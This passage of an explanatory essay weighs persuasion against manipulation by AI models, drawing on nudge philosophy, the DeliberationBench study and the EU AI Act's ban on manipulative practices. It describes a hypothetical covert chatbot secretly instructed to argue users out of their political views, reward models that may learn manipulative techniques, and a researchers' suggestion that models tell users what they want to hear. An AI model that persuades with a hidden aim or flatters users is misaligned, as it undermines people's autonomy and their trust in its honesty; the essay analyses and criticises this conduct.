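The best reply to Hausman and Welch comes from Neil Levy, who argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that nudges don't bypass reasoning. In his view, well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. For example, a new employee might sensibly treat a pension default as a hint about what her employer recommends. This argument makes defaults look more like arguments, but it does less to defend decoys. Shoppers often learn something by comparing prices, and a seller who uses a decoy exploits that habit by setting a price only for comparison.

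Hausman and Welch concede that persuasion is rarely purely rational, since a soft smile or an air of authority may succeed where the argument would not. But they see an important difference in aim between arguing with facts and exploiting inattention. That difference is hard to find in a language model when a reward model selects its replies by their predicted effect on someone's opinion, because a sound argument and a trick with the same predicted effect get the same score. The aim has to be judged from the operator's instructions and what the training rewarded.

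Hausman and Welch accept some nudges. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, so some shaping of choices is unavoidable. Cooling-off periods counteract hasty decisions without favouring any option. They worry most about influence that makes people deliberate less well than they otherwise would. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this could threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine knows why she is doing it.

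### Noticing a nudge and resisting it

Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen distinguish transparent nudges from non-transparent ones. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, interpret this to mean that a nudge is transparent if the person can easily find out how someone has arranged the choice, what effect the arrangement tends to have, and that someone chose it for that effect. A user of the covert chatbot built by Velez and colleagues could see that it had mentioned basic income and could guess that such remarks influence people, but she could not easily discover that someone had instructed it to argue against her view.

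De Marco and Douglas reject one argument for transparency, that people can resist only what they can notice. A diner who wants chips, for instance, may take them without noticing that the cafeteria has put the salad at eye level. Conversely, voters who knew that a model would try to persuade them still changed their minds. Transparency and ease of refusal therefore need separate tests.

Transparency still matters because it lets other people check and criticise an influence. Thaler and Sunstein ask governments to use only nudges that they would be able and willing to defend in public. Hausman and Welch want governments to inform people about nudges, even if this makes the nudges less effective. A company with a hidden political instruction in its system prompt would probably not want to publish and defend that instruction, so it would have trouble meeting even Thaler and Sunstein's weaker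 standard.

### Building a skill, or adapting the pressure

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build a skill that people can use for their own purposes. Preselecting a low-energy setting on a heater is a nudge, while teaching a tenant to read her meter and work out what each appliance costs is a boost. She has to cooperate to learn this, and she can keep the skill after the lessons end.

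*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes building AI systems that ask people questions to help them inquire, instead of nudging them along a set path. One objection to boosts is that they take time and motivation, which people who have neglected their pension for years may lack. A more serious objection to using models this way is that questions can steer people too, especially if the model asks only questions whose answers favour its side. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a model that asked people to find their own reasons for changing their minds was about as persuasive as one that argued.

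In *Hypernudge*, the legal scholar Yeung (2017) wrote about software that uses large amounts of data to keep adapting a nudge to the person. The abstract describes systems that find otherwise invisible patterns in data and use them to steer people's attention and decisions in the direction the designer prefers. For example, a shopping assistant might detect that a customer spends more late at night, save its suggestions for then, and change them whenever she stops responding.

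One reply is that a hypernudge is just a series of ordinary nudges and needs no new theory. A stronger reply is that adaptation has so far added little to a nudge's power in trials of political conversations and exercise prompts, although those trials did not draw on months of someone's private data. Even if adaptation adds nothing, part of Yeung's worry remains, because when everyone sees a different message, customers can't compare what they were shown and a regulator can't judge the system from one example.

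### Five tests and four examples

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any attempt at influence:

1. Can the person easily refuse?
2. Does the person know the aim?
3. Are the claims true?
4. Does the method inform judgement or exploit a bias?
5. Whose interest does it serve?

The last question is needed because people can reason well and still end up with an outcome that isn't good for them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges can be compatible with reasoning well, but that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. The last question is also the hardest to answer. Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by the preferences people would have if errors did not distort them. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this conflicts with evidence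 from behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of preferences to recover.

The table applies the tests to four earlier examples. The covert chatbot entry covers a hypothetical company that uses the method on customers who have not agreed to it.

| Test | Energy message | Offset decoy | Covert chatbot | Fundraising conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse? | Yes | Yes | Each remark, but not the hidden influence | Yes, though saying no may feel awkward |
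| Aim known? | Yes, from the advice | No | No | Yes, once the model asks for money |
| Claims true? | Probably, though savings are estimates | Yes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Informs or exploits? | Mostly informs | Exploits a bias | Gives reasons for one side | Some of both |
| Whose interest? | The public's, and slightly the student's | The seller's, and perhaps the climate's | The company's | The charity's |

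The energy message does best on the tests, although its comparison with other students may work partly through social pressure. The other three show why adding up the test results isn't enough.

The decoy leaves people free to refuse and uses accurate prices, but it does badly on disclosure and method. Someone who cares mainly about honesty will see little wrong with it, while someone who cares about autonomy will still object. True statements also misled people in the conspiracy experiments, so checking facts cannot replace judging the method.

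The fundraising conversation costs the listener money for someone else's benefit, but that alone can't make it manipulative, because every honest appeal for charity does the same. The flashed message about brushing teeth, by contrast, serves the viewer's interest but works without her knowledge. The interest test is therefore a poor way to tell persuasion from manipulation, though it helps show how much harm a manipulative method could do.

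Disclosing a nudge can also reduce the good it does. An airline could add a note that it included the three-quarters offset only to make the full one look attractive. Some travellers would then ignore the decoy, and fewer might pay to offset their flights. Hausman and Welch would accept that loss, but someone who thinks the climate benefit outweighs a small loss of autonomy would not.

Some of the five tests deserve more weight than others. A deliberate lie meant to change someone's decision is manipulative on almost any account, whatever the results of the other tests. A hidden aim counts nearly as much, because it keeps people from protecting themselves, for example by looking for the other side's arguments. By this standard, the covert chatbot is the most manipulative of the four cases, even if every sentence it writes is true and even though it changed few minds in the experiment. The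 decoy is milder because all its options are visible and a careful traveller can ignore the one that makes no sense.

### A standard taken from deliberative polls

To apply the five tests, someone must examine what a model wrote and why. *DeliberationBench* considers only how opinions change. It compares a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a procedure the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

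People may never agree on which way a model should move opinion about taxes, but they might agree on what counts as a fair process for changing opinion. If a model moves people in the same direction as a fair process would across many issues, that is some evidence that its influence is benign.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered voting, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how chatbots should behave. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not told to persuade.

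For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. If a poll raised support for one proposal by 0.8 points out of 10 and lowered it for another by 0.5, a model that moved opinion by +0.4 and −0.2 would match the pattern, though with smaller effects. The two sets of changes were positively related for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the control group showed no such relationship. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities.

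The conversations did not match the polls on polarisation. The polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it essentially unchanged. The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though this rise was not significantly larger than the control group's. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that models may tell users what they want to hear, whereas a discussion group includes people who disagree.

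The standard has several weaknesses. Experts have to choose what goes into the polls' briefing material, and the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracies. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model may also occasionally do better than the poll, for example by supplying a fact the briefing missed.

The other, more basic weakness is that *DeliberationBench* is presented as a test of the process by which people change their minds, but it measures the result. A chatbot that lied to people to win support for the same proposals that deliberation favours would get an excellent score. The researchers acknowledge that similar changes can come from different mechanisms, and they advise against using the benchmark as a target for training models.

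If a model moved opinion against the polls on a group of issues, especially in a direction that profits its maker, someone should read the conversations to find out why. But a good match with the polls cannot show that the model was honest or that its operator had no hidden aim.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the guidelines' formal adoption to July 2025, five months after the Commission first published them.

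The ban applies only if a practice meets four conditions at once:

1. **Market or use.** Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in the real world.
2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.
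3. **Distortion.** The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. A minor influence is not enough.
4. **Harm.** The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability all count.

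A system can be manipulative without anyone intending it. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn high ratings from the people who train it. This could apply to a reward model that gives the highest scores to whatever moves opinion most. By contrast, a chatbot that occasionally gets facts wrong is probably not using a deceptive technique if its provider has warned users and added suitable safeguards.

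The Commission separates manipulation from "lawful persuasion" on much the same grounds as the five tests. Lawful persuasion is open about its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it, while manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. But the harm condition makes the ban much narrower than the Commission's concept of manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban does not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because significant harm is unlikely. Hausman and Welch's flashed message about teeth would presumably be legal under this article for the same reason.

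Applied to the four examples, the conditions give these probable results:

| Example | Banned technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy message | No | No | No |
| Offset decoy | Arguably, since it exploits a bias | Doubtful | No, a few dollars |
| Covert chatbot | Probably, since it hides its aim | Arguably as an aim, but hardly as an effect | Probably not |
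| Fundraising conversation | Not if it is honest | No | No |

The ban would probably apply to none of them. That is reasonable for the energy message and the fundraising conversation, but more surprising for the covert chatbot. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to change users' politics arguably aims at material distortion, which the Commission extends to the formation of opinions. But slightly changing someone's view of basic income does not injure them physically, psychologically or financially, and the Commission mentions harms to society mainly as something that can compound those types of harm. The result might differ for a chatbot that spread falsehoods before an election, because the Commission lists elections among the sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely.

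Small changes would bring the fundraising conversation within the ban. A chatbot that imitated a relative's voice to persuade someone to hand over her savings would be using deception to cause a serious financial loss. The Commission gives a similar scam as an example.

EU consumer law can apply where the AI Act does not. It bans misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and a company can break it even with accurate information if the presentation distorts a consumer's decision. An airline that puts a decoy option on its booking page therefore has more reason to worry about consumer law than about the AI Act, although many ordinary price lists also contain an option that few people buy.

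### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the Act deals with a simpler form of deception, in which people don't know they are talking to a machine. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published that July. Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* adds that the information must be clear and reach users by the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply where it is already obvious that the system is AI, an exception that William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes as narrow.

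The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, did not delay the duty to tell users. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that the amendment deferred a separate duty, under Article 50(2), to mark AI-generated content. That deferral ended on 2 December 2026.

A charity that used a model to raise money in the EU would therefore have to tell donors that they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious. The duty would not cover the decoy, because the traveller sees a price list and never interacts with the model that designed it. It would also not reveal the covert chatbot's aim, because Article 50(1) only requires telling users that the system is an AI, which they already know.

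Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to give people little protection from its arguments, whereas warning them about a model's bias made the model less persuasive. A rule aimed at covert persuasion would therefore have to require companies to disclose any instruction to promote a political or commercial position. Regulators would need access to system prompts and training records to check compliance, since a conversation with the chatbot may never reveal the instruction.
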